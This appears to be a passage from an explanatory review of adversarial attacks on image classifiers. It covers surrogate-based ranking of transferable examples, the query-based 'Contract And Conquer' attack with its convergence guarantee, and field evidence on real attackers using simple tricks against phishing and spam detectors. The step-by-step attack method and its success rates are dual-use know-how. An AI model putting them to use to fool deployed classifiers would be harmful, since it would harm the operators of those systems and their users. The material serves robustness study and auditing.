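An attacker has a one-in-five chance of success against the vision transformer with a random image and a 97% chance with one from the top 5%, without sending any queries. By the formula above, a single attempt with a top-5% image is worthwhile even if the attacker would lose 32 times as much from failure as they would gain from success. Across all 25 pairs of surrogate and target on ImageNet, images from the top 5% succeeded at least 93% of the time.

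Part of the gain may come from choosing photographs that are already hard for networks to classify. Two simpler rankings that used only the surrogate, one based on its confidence in the clean image and the other on its sensitivity to noise, helped in fewer than half of the cases. But Levy and colleagues didn't rank the clean images with all three scoring networks, which would have been a fairer comparison.

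The method works best for an attacker who can choose which image to attack. Someone who wants to alter a particular image, such as one patient's scan, can only choose among perturbations. When the researchers made about 25 perturbations for each image and picked the highest-ranked one, success rose only modestly in many cases. This fits Katzir and Elovici's finding that success depends more on the image than on the perturbation.

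Ranking also can't help much when almost no examples transfer. On road signs, 2.6% of all examples made on a ResNet-18 fooled a Swin transformer, compared with 37% of the top-ranked 5%. Even a perfect ranking would have reached only 53%, because there weren't enough successful examples to fill the top 5%.

The chest X-ray tests come closest to an attack on a private model built from a public one, since all the networks were ImageNet models fine-tuned on X-rays. When the surrogate and target had different architectures, 22% to 45% of all examples transferred. When they had the same architecture, 85% to 99% transferred for four of the five architectures, and 47% for the vision transformer. An attacker who knows the backbone may therefore not need to rank the examples.

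In all these tests, however, the attacker's networks learnt from the same training set as the target. If the target's training set were private, the scores might be less reliable, and the attacker couldn't check them without querying the target. Ranking is compatible with Katzir and Elovici's warning to the extent that an attacker can often find an image that is very likely to work, but can't be certain that it will.

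### What a guaranteed attack guarantees

An attacker who can query the target can correct the surrogate during the attack. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) describe such an attack in *Contract And Conquer* and prove that, under certain assumptions, it finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. The attack needs only the target's labels, though it can also use scores.

1. The attacker picks the photograph to attack, finds similar ones in a public collection and asks the target to label them. The experiments used 300 images, including the original.
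2. They train a small surrogate to reproduce those labels.
3. They make an adversarial example on the surrogate, using momentum, and send it to the target.
4. If it fails, they add it to the training data with the target's label and retrain the surrogate. The next example has to stay closer to this one than this one was to the example before, and the attacker returns to step 3.

The proof relies on the shrinking distance in step 4. The retrained surrogate must give the failed example the same label as the target does, with some margin $\varepsilon$ in the surrogate's scores ($\delta$ is the perturbation budget). If the next example is close enough to the failed one, the surrogate must give both the same label. The next example fools the surrogate, so the surrogate must also mislabel the failed one. Since the target gives the failed example the same label as the surrogate does, that example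 must have fooled the target after all.

Let $\gamma$ be the most that the surrogate's scores can change per unit of pixel change, and let each distance be at most $t$ times the last, with $t$ below 1. The attack then succeeds by round $n-1$, where $n$ satisfies

$$t^{\,n-1}\,\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

The experiments used $\delta = 0.125$ and $t = 0.99$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1 and $\gamma$ were 100, the guarantee would take effect after 481 rounds. The attacker was limited to 500 queries per ImageNet image and had only 200 left after the first step, so with values like these the guarantee would not explain the attack's 100% success rate on 100 images. Most of the older query attacks in the comparison also succeeded every time, though usually with larger changes to individual pixels.

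The guarantee also assumes that step 3 always finds an image that fools the surrogate, however small the search area becomes. This would fail for a target with no adversarial examples within the budget, because the attack would eventually be unable to find one on a surrogate that copied the target accurately. The attacker can check the assumption in each round, but can't know beforehand that it will hold. Chistyakova and Pautov list weakening the assumption as future work.

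The changes to the images were also large. The largest pixel change averaged 0.12 to 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale (31 to 42 levels out of 255), about two to three times the common limit of 16 levels. Three of the four ImageNet averages were above the stated budget of 0.125, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The attack used about 490 queries per ImageNet image, close to the limit, partly because it keeps searching for a smaller change after its first success. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, more than half of the systems allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries or none. The method is therefore of little use to the person at the airport, who can't fail once. It suits an auditor who has permission to query a model, and Chistyakova and Pautov propose it for showing that a model doesn't meet a robustness standard.

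### What attackers have been seen to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that criminals use any of these methods. They found no case caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI.

They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and sent them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades.

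This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it excluded any page that made the detector confidently wrong, as a strong adversarial example can. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

They think time and money explain the preference for simple methods. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. But among the top teams, the third-placed team submitted first and the winners submitted last. An attacker who is short of time might therefore prefer the method with more queries, yet research papers usually report the number of queries and not the working hours. Of 88 papers on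 attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

Fooling the model may not be enough either, because a system can have other defences. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, some of which don't use machine learning, and the early ones are meant to stop attacks that send many queries. Its response also isn't immediate, so an attacker may not learn which attempt failed or why. This makes it harder to use an attack that relies on the target's responses, or to check whether a ranking was right.

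Later security papers have taken up the argument. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers might try random changes and keep the best one instead of computing gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query. An attacker has less freedom to make small changes to software or network traffic than to a photograph, so this evidence applies less directly to image classifiers.
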